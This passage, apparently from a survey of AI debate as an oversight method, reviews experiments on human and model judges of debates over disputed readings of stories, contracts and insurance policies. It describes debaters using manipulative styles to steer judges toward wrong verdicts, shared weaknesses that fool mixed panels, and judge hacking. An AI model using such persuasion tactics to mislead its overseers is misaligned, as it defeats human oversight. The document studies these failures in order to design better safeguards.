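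Judges of the plain debates were right 37 times out of 72, or 51%, about what guessing would give. Judges of the altered debates were right 52% of the time, because the styles pushed some judges towards the culprit and others towards the innocent suspect, and the effects on accuracy cancelled out. The low starting accuracy matters more, because these judges had little evidence to go on, and a style probably has less effect when the transcript contains a line that settles the question. Human judges in the debates run by Khan and colleagues were right 88% of the time, and nobody has tried the four styles on debates like those.

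#### What judges relied on

Two-thirds of the judges explained their choice, and their accuracy varied widely by story: 72% for the quarterback, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase.

In the necklace story, the clue is the marks that a guest's pointed heels left in the carpet. The innocent suspect is a colonel whose baggy suit has large pockets. Both details are in the story, and the judge had to decide which of them was meaningful. Of the 34 judges who based their verdict on physical evidence, 29 chose correctly, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many of those 16 had reasoned that the pockets gave the colonel somewhere to hide a necklace.

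Across all four stories, judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the others 46%. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges towards such evidence might help, but the support for this advice comes largely from the necklace story. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, and only three judges cited any in the other two stories. Relying on physical evidence didn't protect judges from the styles either, since 31 of the 45 who relied on it in altered debates sided with the altered player. One judge who reached the wrong verdict in a choice between two porters admitted to going by gut feeling: "I can identify with porter 3's demeanor."

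Few people noticed the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 55% of judges of altered debates reported some biased arguments, but so did 49% of judges of plain ones. Only 30% correctly named the biased player. These judges had sided with that player less often than other judges had (48% compared with 63%), but their verdicts were no more accurate. The question came after the verdict, so some may have called a player biased because they had already rejected that player's case. Experience of judging debates did not make people more accurate, and knowing about a particular style did not stop them from being swayed by it.

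### What the judge already believes

A judge who is sure that no daughter would lie to her sick mother already leans toward one verdict when the debate about Marta begins. Experiments on QuALITY stories provide little evidence about this problem, because their judges usually started close to 50–50. Two experiments with factual claims provide more, but neither involved a text whose meaning was in dispute, so they are evidence only about how judges behave.

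#### Claims about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. GPT-4o argued about claims that experts had checked against the scientific literature, such as the claim that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The judges could question the players and gave an answer before and after each session.

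| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about 7 points from debate, but a lone adviser affected them differently. Debate's lead over consultancy was therefore about 15 points among mainstream judges and under 5 points among sceptics, and the sceptics' lead was not statistically significant. Mainstream judges who began with the right answer and then met an adviser arguing for the wrong one kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time. Their sensible general views did not protect them, perhaps because they had never needed to defend those views on a specific point. Across all sessions with mainstream judges, the judge went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6%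 of debates.

#### Claims about science and technology

Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment, in which 507 people each judged only one debate or consultancy. The claims concerned ten developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

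The 16-point gain is less impressive than it looks because the debate group happened to start below 50%. Guessing at random the second time would have raised the group's score by almost 9 points. The published percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges were right after the debate, which alone is not clearly better than chance. Two other groups also read a debate and answered the same question again before any discussion. Across all three groups, some 320 people, the share of correct answers rose from about 48% to 59%. That gain is harder to attribute to chance and closer to the one Rahman and colleagues found.

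Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved after debates and Claude Sonnet 4 apparently got worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information. Their models already knew most of the facts and began at around 85%, whereas the models in Khan and colleagues' experiment could not have known what happened in the hidden stories. If so, debate should help more with unfamiliar texts. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading debates. It may have been unable to weigh the arguments.

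The researchers also instructed models to hold true or false general beliefs. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The models were told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the arguments were good enough, and the researchers concede that the results may show how models handle conflicting instructions. In a similar test, Rahman and colleagues found that model judges given human-like backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for those without them. It is therefore unclear whether an assigned point of view helps a model judge.

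### Position, length and other habits of model judges

A judge has a position bias if its verdict on the same two arguments depends on which it reads first. Suppose the judge would give the right answer a probability of 60% on the evidence alone, or odds of 1.5 to 1, but its bias doubles the odds of whichever answer comes first. The right answer then gets 75% when it comes first and 43% when it comes second, so the judge picks it only when it comes first. A length bias works the same way, but favors the longer argument regardless of order.

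*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found both biases in model judges, along with a preference for their own writing and too much attention to style and grammar. In the one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, human workers also favoured longer arguments.

Sternlicht and colleagues had 23 models rate 631 speeches on controversial topics from 1 to 5, and compared their ratings with those of 15 people per speech. The larger models mostly ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to speeches by older programs. They were not this harsh on speeches by newer programs. The five models chosen as judges for a second test all rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters, though no people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches. Because the ratings measured quality and had no right answers, a model can rate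 speeches as people do and still be poor at telling which of two readings a text supports.

Model judges may also approve too readily. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, wrong acceptances made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats. The weakest judge accepted wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about equally often. The critic invented objections in about 1% of cases on the grid puzzles and 3% to 11% on the programming problems, so judges can't correct for leniency by believing every objection.

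### Swapping the order

Judging each debate in both orders, as Khan and colleagues recommended, removes almost all of the position bias in the example above, because 75% and 43% average 59%. Swapping the order has no effect on a length bias. If the wrong answer has the longer argument, the right one gets 43% in both orders. Swapping doesn't reduce the effect of jargon or fallacies either, because they remain in the speech whether it comes first or second. Equal length limits keep a player from gaining an advantage by padding, but there is no comparable limit on sounding authoritative.

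Swapping the order of the speeches is also harder in some formats than in others. If the players write simultaneously, the experimenters can show the same speeches the other way round, but if each player replies to the last speech, the players have to hold a new debate. A person can't read the same debate afresh, so each order needs its own judges.

Liu and colleagues report a substantial effect of speaking order, but their design can't separate it from differences between the stories. Judges were right 63% of the time when the player accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that player spoke second. That player always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and always second in the other two, so the gap may exist because the first two stories were easier.

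### Taking a vote

Another remedy is to have several judges vote. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% |
| 75% | 84% | 93% |

A majority vote among judges removes errors they make separately but reinforces errors that most of them share. In the briefcase story, 29% of the judges who explained themselves were right, so a panel of three would have been right about 20% of the time. A player who exploits a weakness that most judges share would do better against a panel than against one judge.

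Carro and colleagues calculated how accurate their human judges would have been if they had voted in groups. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by the judges' confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study. Most of this improvement came from the debate. Individual judges from the same pool were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so ordinary voting added about one point and weighted voting about four. Three independent judges with that accuracy should have reached 67% by ordinary voting. The groups varied in size and there were only about 72 of them, so the shortfall may be due to chance, but it could also arise because judges who read the same transcript tend to make the same mistakes.

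Voting did not significantly help panels of models, and seven judges did no better than three. Each panel was made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers had given most of the copies the same belief, so the majority often shared the same error.

### Discussion and mixed panels

Judges can also talk to each other before they decide. In the human groups of Carro and colleagues, discussion barely changed accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. In panels of three identical models that had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The judge in the minority gave way in 54% of cases and judges in the majority in only 5%, so whether a judge gave way depended more on being outnumbered than on being wrong. When the panels did not have to agree, a judge who alone held the right answer abandoned it more often (26%) than a judge who alone held a wrong answer adopted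 the right one (18%).

Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the danger. Carro's team tested this with panels of seven judges drawn from five different models and given different personal backgrounds. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The difference was in the same direction for panels of three, but it could have been due to chance.

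The result is promising but preliminary. The models and the backgrounds varied together, so either could have caused the gain. The researchers did not test diverse panels that voted without discussion. Discussion between one person and two models gave no significant improvement. The players were also not trying to fool anyone in particular, whereas the argument for juries is about players who have learned the judge's weaknesses.

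The six models that Liu and colleagues used for screening offer a rough test of that harder case, because they came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the researchers had selected the altered debates for their effect on this mixed panel. In the plain debate about the school trophy, five of the six models identified the culprit. In eight altered versions, the other player used one of the styles. Most of the panel accused the innocent suspect in three of these, and in one of the three all six models did. Four versions ended in a tie, and the panel reached the right verdict in only one. Different models can evidently share a weakness, so one style may fool most of a mixed panel, even though the player has more judges to fool. The debates selected for fooling models also moved people.

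### Trusting only confident verdicts

An overseer could also accept a verdict only when the judge is confident. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 74% of judges who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100 after a debate were right, compared with 61.3% of all judges. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left just 27.6% of the verdicts. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where players could quote from the story, confident verdicts were right 94% of the time.

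Confidence was less useful in the study by Rahman and colleagues, where judges were overconfident, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies and only a little worse than they did after debates.

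In the detective stories, a judge's confidence was no guide to accuracy. Of the 369 judges, 107 rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7, and fewer than half of those were right. In the altered debates, more confident judges were also somewhat more likely to have sided with the altered player (*p* = 0.048). A confidence threshold would have discarded the doubtful judges and kept many of those persuaded by the altered player's style. Before relying on a threshold, an overseer would need to test it on debates with known answers, using the same kind of text and players as persuasive as those being supervised.

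## When competent readers disagree about the text

An overseer can test a judge on debates with known answers only if readers agree on the answers, and for many texts they don't. Two careful lawyers can read one clause in opposite ways, and critics have argued about some poems for generations. Experimenters can estimate how many errors an answer key contains, but that doesn't help with texts that have no answer key.

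Nobody can calculate a judge's accuracy without an answer key, but the judge still gives a verdict. The verdict records which case one judge found stronger after hearing particular players answer a particular question. Whether it is also evidence about the text depends on what makes one reading better than another. If a judge gives a reading a 70% probability, it should be possible to say what has a 70% chance of being true. Critics and philosophers have proposed very different accounts of what makes a reading correct or better than its rivals.

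### Four accounts of what makes a reading right

#### What the author meant

The American critic E. D. Hirsch argued in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) that a text means what its author meant by it, as far as the words can convey that to other people. He distinguished this meaning from the text's significance, which is how the text relates to a reader's concerns and can differ from reader to reader. Since readers can rarely be certain what an author meant, he treated each reading as a hypothesis and asked which the evidence makes most probable.

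One of Hirsch's examples is Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal", in which a dead girl rolls round with the earth among "rocks, and stones, and trees". Cleanth Brooks found horror at her lifelessness in these lines, while F. W. Bateson found consolation, because she has joined the life of nature. The words allow both readings, but Hirsch thought Bateson's more probable because Wordsworth tended to regard rocks and trees as alive at that time.

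This account suits debate in one respect, because there is a fact about what the author meant. A verdict can therefore be right even if nobody can confirm it, and a verdict of 70% gives the probability that the author meant what the claim says. But the players would need to quote letters, drafts and the author's other works. If the software verifies only quotations from the story, the judge never sees the kind of evidence that decided Hirsch's example.

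The main objection is older than Hirsch's book. In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that critics usually can't know an author's intention, and that it is a poor standard for them anyway. If the poet succeeded, the poem shows what the poet was trying to do, and if not, a letter explaining the intention is only evidence of an intention the poem didn't carry out. Contracts add another difficulty, because the two parties may have meant different things.

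#### Arguments without a final court

The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur held that writing frees a text from its author's intentions. In *The Model of the Text* (1971), he described readers as guessing how the parts of a text form a whole and then testing the guess. He agreed with Hirsch that the test can show only that a reading is probable, and he compared it to arguing a case in court, where each side tries to defeat the other's claim. Some readings are better than others, because a text allows only a limited range of them. But a court's decision is final only because the state enforces it. Criticism has no such final decision, and Ricoeur wrote that if it did, we would call that decision violence.

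This account is the closest of the four to a debate before a judge, but it makes the verdict provisional, since a win means that nobody has defeated the reading yet. Experimenters who accept this should publish the transcript with the verdict and let a new player appeal with evidence that the earlier players missed. Training a model on verdicts fits the account badly, because the model has already changed by the time anyone can appeal.

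The main objection, from Hirsch's position, is that a reading can be probable only if something would make it correct. If a reading does not have to match the author's meaning, and two critics have each answered every objection to their reading, no further fact makes one of them right. Ricoeur can explain why a reading has survived criticism so far, but it is less clear what would make it correct.

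#### Communities of readers

The American critic Stanley Fish denied in *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980) that readers can appeal to neutral evidence in a text. He argued that readers belong to interpretive communities, groups that have learned the same habits of reading, and that these habits determine what they notice and count as evidence. Fish once left a list of linguists' surnames on a blackboard and told his next class, which was studying religious poetry, that it was a poem. The students readily found religious symbols in it.

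He also discusses two critics of William Blake's poem "The Tyger" who drew opposite conclusions from the word "forests". Kathleen Raine thought the tiger was evil, partly because Blake associated forests with the fallen world. Hirsch, writing as a critic of Blake, thought the poem celebrated the tiger, and to him the forests suggested tall, straight, orderly shapes. In a debate, software would verify for both players that the word appears in the poem, but this wouldn't help the judge decide between them.

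On this account, a verdict measures what the judge's community finds convincing. Judges from another community might reach the opposite verdict without anyone having made a mistake. Experimenters should therefore recruit judges from the group whose reading matters, such as policyholders for an insurance policy, and report who the judges were.

The main objection to Fish's view is that it implies a whole community of readers can never be wrong. Readers sometimes seem to discover that everyone had overlooked a line. Fish can call this a change of opinion, but he can call it the correction of an error only by the community's new standards. His view is also hard to apply, because nobody knows exactly where a community ends. When two contract lawyers disagree, one of them may be misreading by standards they share, or they may belong to different communities.

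#### Fit, then the best light

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin divided interpretation into two stages. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he imagines several novelists writing one novel in turn, a chapter each, so that each has to interpret the earlier chapters before continuing the story. A reading must first fit the existing chapters, which rules out any that leaves large parts of the text unexplained. If more than one reading fits, the novelist chooses the one that makes the novel the best it can be. Dworkin thought judges should treat earlier laws and decisions in much the same way.

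A debate could follow the same two stages. The players would first argue about how well each reading fits the text, mostly by quoting it, and the judge would reject any reading that fitted badly. They would then argue about which of the remaining readings was better. The experimenters would have to tell the judge what "better" means for this kind of text. A better reading might make a story more moving or surprising, or make a contract fairer or more suited to the purpose of the deal.

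Critics usually object that the second stage lets judges read their own values into the text. Two judges who agree about fit may still disagree about what makes a story good, and quoting the text can't settle that disagreement. Fish also objected to the first stage. He argued that if readers' habits determine what they see in a text, they have no uninterpreted text to test fit against.

### One passage under four standards

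The Marta passage shows how much the choice of standard matters. Suppose one player argues that Marta is deceiving her mother, and the other argues that reading the old letter aloud is a ritual they share, so the mother knows no post has come. Suppose also that the author wrote six other stories about families, and in five of them someone hides bad news from a relative.

| Standard | What the players argue about | Possible verdict |
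|---|---|---|
| Hirsch | What this author probably meant, given her other stories | Deception, at about 83% |
| Ricoeur | Which reading makes more sense of the whole passage. Deception explains why the story opens with the postman, but nothing shows what the mother believes | Deception, until somebody makes a better case for the ritual |
| Fish | What the creases are evidence of, for this group of readers | Deception among fans of detective stories, who see a clue; ritual among nurses, who see a familiar comfort |
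| Dworkin | Whether both readings fit, and which makes the better story | Either, depending on whether the judge prefers a daughter who bears a secret alone or two women who protect each other |

The 83% is five out of six, which assumes that the creases and the clock are equally likely under both readings. Six stories are little evidence, and a letter from the author explaining the scene could overturn the verdict.

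If two judges of this debate gave opposite verdicts, an experimenter would need to know which standard each had used to tell whether either had made a mistake. In most instructions, experimenters ask judges which answer is right without specifying a standard. This does little harm with QuALITY questions, because careful readers mostly agreed on the answers, whatever standards they had in mind.

### Contracts and court cases

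Legal texts are well suited to studying disagreement because people already argue about them before judges, but some experiments on them still use an answer key. In *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026) ran debates on contract questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks with labelled answers. They compared debates between two advocates alone with debates that also had a language-model judge. Adding the judge improved accuracy in all three set-ups, each using a single model throughout.

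Because the model was the same, the gain probably came from a separate look at the arguments rather than from a more capable judge. The experiment supports using a judge for contract questions with accepted answers, but it can't show what a judge contributes when lawyers disagree.

#### Measuring a judge without a key

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, chose cases with no accepted answer. They used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four advocate models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote a total of 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of each case. In each trial, a judge model read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner. The researchers ran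 about 24,000 trials with 20 judges, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

They could not measure accuracy, so they measured how far the verdict depended on who was arguing. They assigned the advocates to sides at random. If a judge responded only to the merits of the cases, each advocate should therefore win about half the time. For two advocates who won *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* trials against each other, the judge's persuadability is

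*p*₂ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

If one advocate wins 300 of 400 trials and the other wins 100, *p*₂ is 200/800, or 0.25. *p*₂ is 0 when both win equally often and 0.5 when one always wins.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of trials, which corresponds to a persuadability of 0.08 to 0.20. With the large proprietary models as judges, it won about 60% to 63%. In the most unequal pairings, it won from 63% to over 90%, depending on the judge.

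Some of this influence is desirable, because a judge should respond to better arguments. A judge who tosses a coin or always picks the first speaker would also score close to 0, so a low score is not necessarily good. Suttle and Lillis report signs that some of their less persuadable judges were failing to tell strong arguments from weak ones.

The researchers also tried to separate what advocates argued from how they argued it. In half the trials, advocates received a summary of the arguments lawyers made in the real case. This should have narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger advocates if the weaker ones were losing because they missed good points. For most judges, average persuadability changed by less than 0.03, which suggests that missed points were not the main reason weaker advocates lost.

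The judges read case summaries rather than the disputed legal wording, so the experiment tests legal argument in general more than the meaning of a clause. But its method would work for stories. An experimenter could give each reading of the Marta passage to several different players and count how often it won. If the deception reading won no matter who argued for it, the verdict would reflect something about the passage or the judge. If it won only when the strongest player argued for it, the verdict would mainly reflect that player's skill.

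### Changing the wording of the question

American judges often ask what a legal term would mean to ordinary speakers of English. This resembles Fish's standard, with the public as the community. The federal judge Kevin Newsom has asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". He reasoned that chatbots had learned from so much everyday writing that they could help show how people use such words.

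Purushothama, Min and colleagues found in *Not ready for the bench* (2025) that the models' answers change with the wording of the prompt, and they give the details in *Prompting from the bench* (2026). They asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 insurance disputes, wording the question in nine ways. One version asked "yes or no", another asked "no or yes", and others asked whether the person was *not* covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or which of two lettered options was right. For comparison, they had answers from more than 1,300 American speakers of English, about 30 for each dispute.

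The models gave the same judgement under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Some wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered. But even without the four most disruptive wordings, the judgements were unanimous for only 33% of items. With the plain yes-or-no question, three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes.

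GPT-4 did much better than these totals suggest. It gave the same judgement for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Its answers to the plain question could correctly predict the majority human view in 83% of cases, if the researchers chose the best cut-off after seeing the human answers. Always predicting "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers consider one error in six too many for a court.

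The models are old, and the researchers chose ones with little training beyond the basic stages because the argument about everyday writing depends on those stages. The results don't show how stable current models are. The models were also given no arguments, and a debate might make their answers more stable by drawing attention to the policy instead of the phrasing.

One of the disputes shows how the wording of a question can change which issue readers consider. Belinda's policy covers "Escape of Water", defined as damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. She fills her bath with paint to dip her sculptures, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her, but only 17% of people did. The prompt asked GPT-4 to consider only how people would understand "internal source", and a bath is plainly inside the house. The people may have been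 thinking about whether paint is water. Debates on these two questions could therefore end in opposite verdicts on the same insurance claim, with sound reasoning in both.

### Telling judges how to interpret

If judges disagree because they use different standards, giving them the same standard should reduce their disagreement. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested this on written rules for AI systems. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's principles for its Claude models. Five open models then read real conversations between people and a chatbot and judged whether the chatbot's response complied with each rule.

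Without further guidance, the five models often disagreed. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85% of the conversations.

The researchers then tested the five rules that had caused the most disagreement on 5,000 conversations. They gave the models one of 12 methods of interpretation, adapted from principles that courts use. For example, the "narrow" method follows a rule's wording, while the "broad" method follows its purpose. These two methods could lead a model to opposite verdicts on the same response. When given no method, the models usually reached the same verdict as they did with the broad method, although most leaned towards the narrow one for some rules, including one about avoiding toxicity and racism.

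He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the judges finds that a response complies, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy, which measures disagreement among the five judges, is 0 when they all agree, 0.72 for a 4–1 split, and 0.97 for a 3–2 split. For all five rules, average entropy was highest or nearly highest when the judges were given no method to follow. Almost any method reduced disagreement about the rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

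Allowing fewer methods can increase disagreement, although the researchers argue that in theory it never can. Suppose ten of the 12 methods lead to "complies" and two to "violates", which gives an entropy of 0.65. If the judges may use only two methods, one from each group, the entropy rises to 1. Prescribing a single method avoids this problem if all the judges apply it the same way.

Agreement also doesn't show that the method was good. Five judges who all read a rule narrowly may agree on a verdict that defeats the rule's purpose. Since the researchers picked the rules with the most disagreement, a prescribed method would probably make less difference to the other 51.

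### Judges who take sides

Sometimes the best verdict is that neither reading wins. Language models seem able to recognise such cases when they answer a question themselves, but less able when they judge other answers. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas to matters of taste, and gave them to five models in several roles:

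- As an answerer, the model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable.
- As a judge, it read a short answer for each side. It either compared the two and could declare a tie, or scored each separately from 0 to 10.
- In a debate, two copies of the model argued assigned sides for three rounds. A third copy named a winner or declared a tie, and judged the transcript in both orders.

The models were generally most neutral as answerers. They took sides most often when comparing two answers directly, even though they could declare a tie. Nearly every model was also less neutral in debates than as an answerer on controversial questions, matters of taste, unsolved scientific questions, moral dilemmas and questions about causes.

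The copies that argued had to take a side, so the important result is how rarely the copy judging them declared a tie. This rate hardly depended on which models were debating. Experimenters could therefore measure how often a judge declares ties before using it, without testing it with every pair of players.

The questions closest to textual interpretation were partly an exception. They gave the beginning and end of a very short story and asked which of two events better explained the end. On these questions, two of the five models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, were more neutral after a debate than when they answered directly. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that debate may sometimes lead a model to treat both explanations as reasonable. The judge may instead have been unable to decide.

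These results don't prove that the judges were biased towards one opinion. The criteria for comparing answers included qualities such as helpfulness and depth, so a judge could prefer the better-written answer without believing it. A tie was also not always the obvious verdict, since some questions could qualify even if as many as 70% of people gave the same answer. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

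### Missing the second reading

A judge can't declare a tie between two readings if it has noticed only one. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, some of them recent, on 236 questions about language, literature and logic. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote the questions and ideal answers, and six of them graded the responses. The best model, Claude Fable 5, earned 72.3% of the available marks. The average for all 17 was 45.3% on logic and 36.9% on literary and textual questions.

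In one question, a speaker says they have a lot of backstory to tell, and someone replies, "Drop the lore man." The reply can mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out", and the ideal answer gives both meanings. DeepSeek R1 confidently answered that the listener did not want to hear the backstory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview confidently answered that the listener did. Gemini mentioned the other meaning but dismissed it, although nothing in the exchange rules it out.

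Foster and colleagues list ambiguity as a weakness of even the strongest models, but they don't report a separate score for it, so it's unclear how large the weakness is. Each answer had only one human grader, who could see which model had written it.

A debate could help here. Working alone, neither DeepSeek R1 nor Gemini presented both meanings as open. If each had argued for its own reading, the judge would have heard both. But the ideal answer includes both meanings, so a judge who had to name a winner would have discarded half of it.

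Judges can also make the opposite mistake and accept a second meaning that isn't there. In another question, Rob gives Jane a gardener's phone number. She asks where he got "this number", and he says a vintage shop. The joke is that "number" can also mean a piece of clothing, and Rob is wearing a bright shirt. GPT-OSS 120B instead claimed that Rob had bought a record and given Jane the track number of a song about a gardener. Of the two models that graded the answers, Qwen3 14B gave this explanation full marks and GPT-5.6 Sol gave it none. A judge like Qwen3 14B might call a clear passage ambiguous because one player invented a clever alternative.

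### How a debate could deal with disagreement

#### Fix the standard beforehand

The experimenters can choose a standard of interpretation before the players write anything, and give it to both the players and the judge. For the Marta passage, they could ask what the author most probably meant, or which reading most readers would accept. For Belinda's policy, they could ask how ordinary policyholders would understand the whole definition. The players would then know which evidence counts, and two judges who reached opposite verdicts would at least have answered the same question.

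The best evidence that choosing a standard of interpretation reduces disagreement comes from He and colleagues, although their judges applied rules without hearing a debate. But whoever chooses the standard may also decide the result. A narrow reading of Belinda's policy excludes paint, while a reading based on the policy's purpose might include it. The standard should therefore be chosen before anyone knows which side it favours, and the verdict should name it. "Not covered, as ordinary policyholders would read the definition" is a more modest claim than "not covered", and easier to test.

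#### Allow a tie

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes what people lose when a model settles on one of several legitimate meanings. In one example, a tutoring chatbot answered a question about the green light in *The Great Gatsby* by saying that it "represents my yearning for the past and my hope to reunite with Daisy". Readers have interpreted the light in many ways. The chatbot was apparently speaking as Gatsby, which partly excuses the answer, but a student could still conclude that the symbol has one settled meaning.

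Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. An insurer must either pay Belinda's claim or refuse it, so a tied debate only passes the decision to someone else. A student reading *Gatsby*, by contrast, doesn't need a winner. Experimenters should decide whether to allow ties based on how people will use the verdict.

Experimenters who let a judge declare a tie need to test it on passages that experts consider ambiguous and on others that experts consider clear, and count both missed ties and unnecessary ones. Questions like "Drop the lore man" could serve as the ambiguous passages. The experiment by Radharapu and colleagues showed that offering the option of a tie isn't enough, and a judge that always declared one would look perfectly neutral if experimenters only counted ties. A tie should also come with a separate grade for each reading, as Hershcovich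 and colleagues propose.

Ties also change the players' incentives. Suppose a win earns 1 point, a loss earns 0 and a tie earns each player 0.5. A player who expects to win only 20% of the time would do better to confuse the judge into declaring a tie. If a tie earned only 0.2, that player would gain nothing by causing confusion. But when a passage is truly ambiguous, both players would then have a reason to hide the ambiguity, because each would expect more points from a contest they might win than from an honest tie.

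Another approach is to debate whether the text is ambiguous. One player would argue that the text leaves both readings open, and the other that something in it rules one out. The judge could then name a winner even if the text is ambiguous. But the first player can nearly always think of some alternative reading, as GPT-OSS 120B did with the record shop, so the judge would need to know how plausible a reading must be to count. None of the experiments described here has tried this.

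#### Report the split among judges

Panels can reduce some kinds of bias and also show disagreement. If six of ten judges choose deception, the experimenters can report a 6–4 split instead of announcing that deception won. But even if the ten judges were a random sample of readers, that split would be compatible with anything from about 31% to 83% of all readers favouring deception (a 95% confidence interval). Ten copies of one model would tell us even less than ten such readers. With 100 randomly sampled judges split 60–40, the range would be about 50% to 69%.

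A split also doesn't show why the judges disagreed. Experimenters can look for the reason by repeating the debate and changing one thing at a time:

| What to change | What it means if the verdicts change too | Who found such changes |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the question | The judges are reacting to phrasing, or the new wording asks something different | Purushothama and colleagues |
| The players | The verdict depends partly on skill in arguing | Suttle and Lillis |
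| The method of interpretation | The judges agree about the words but not about the standard | He and colleagues |

If judges using the same standard still disagree, and the split stays much the same with other wordings and other players, the text itself probably supports both readings. The experimenters can then check whether different groups of readers favor different readings. If nearly all the detective-story fans choose deception and nearly all the nurses choose the ritual, an overall result of 50–50 would hide this difference, so the experimenters should report the two groups separately.
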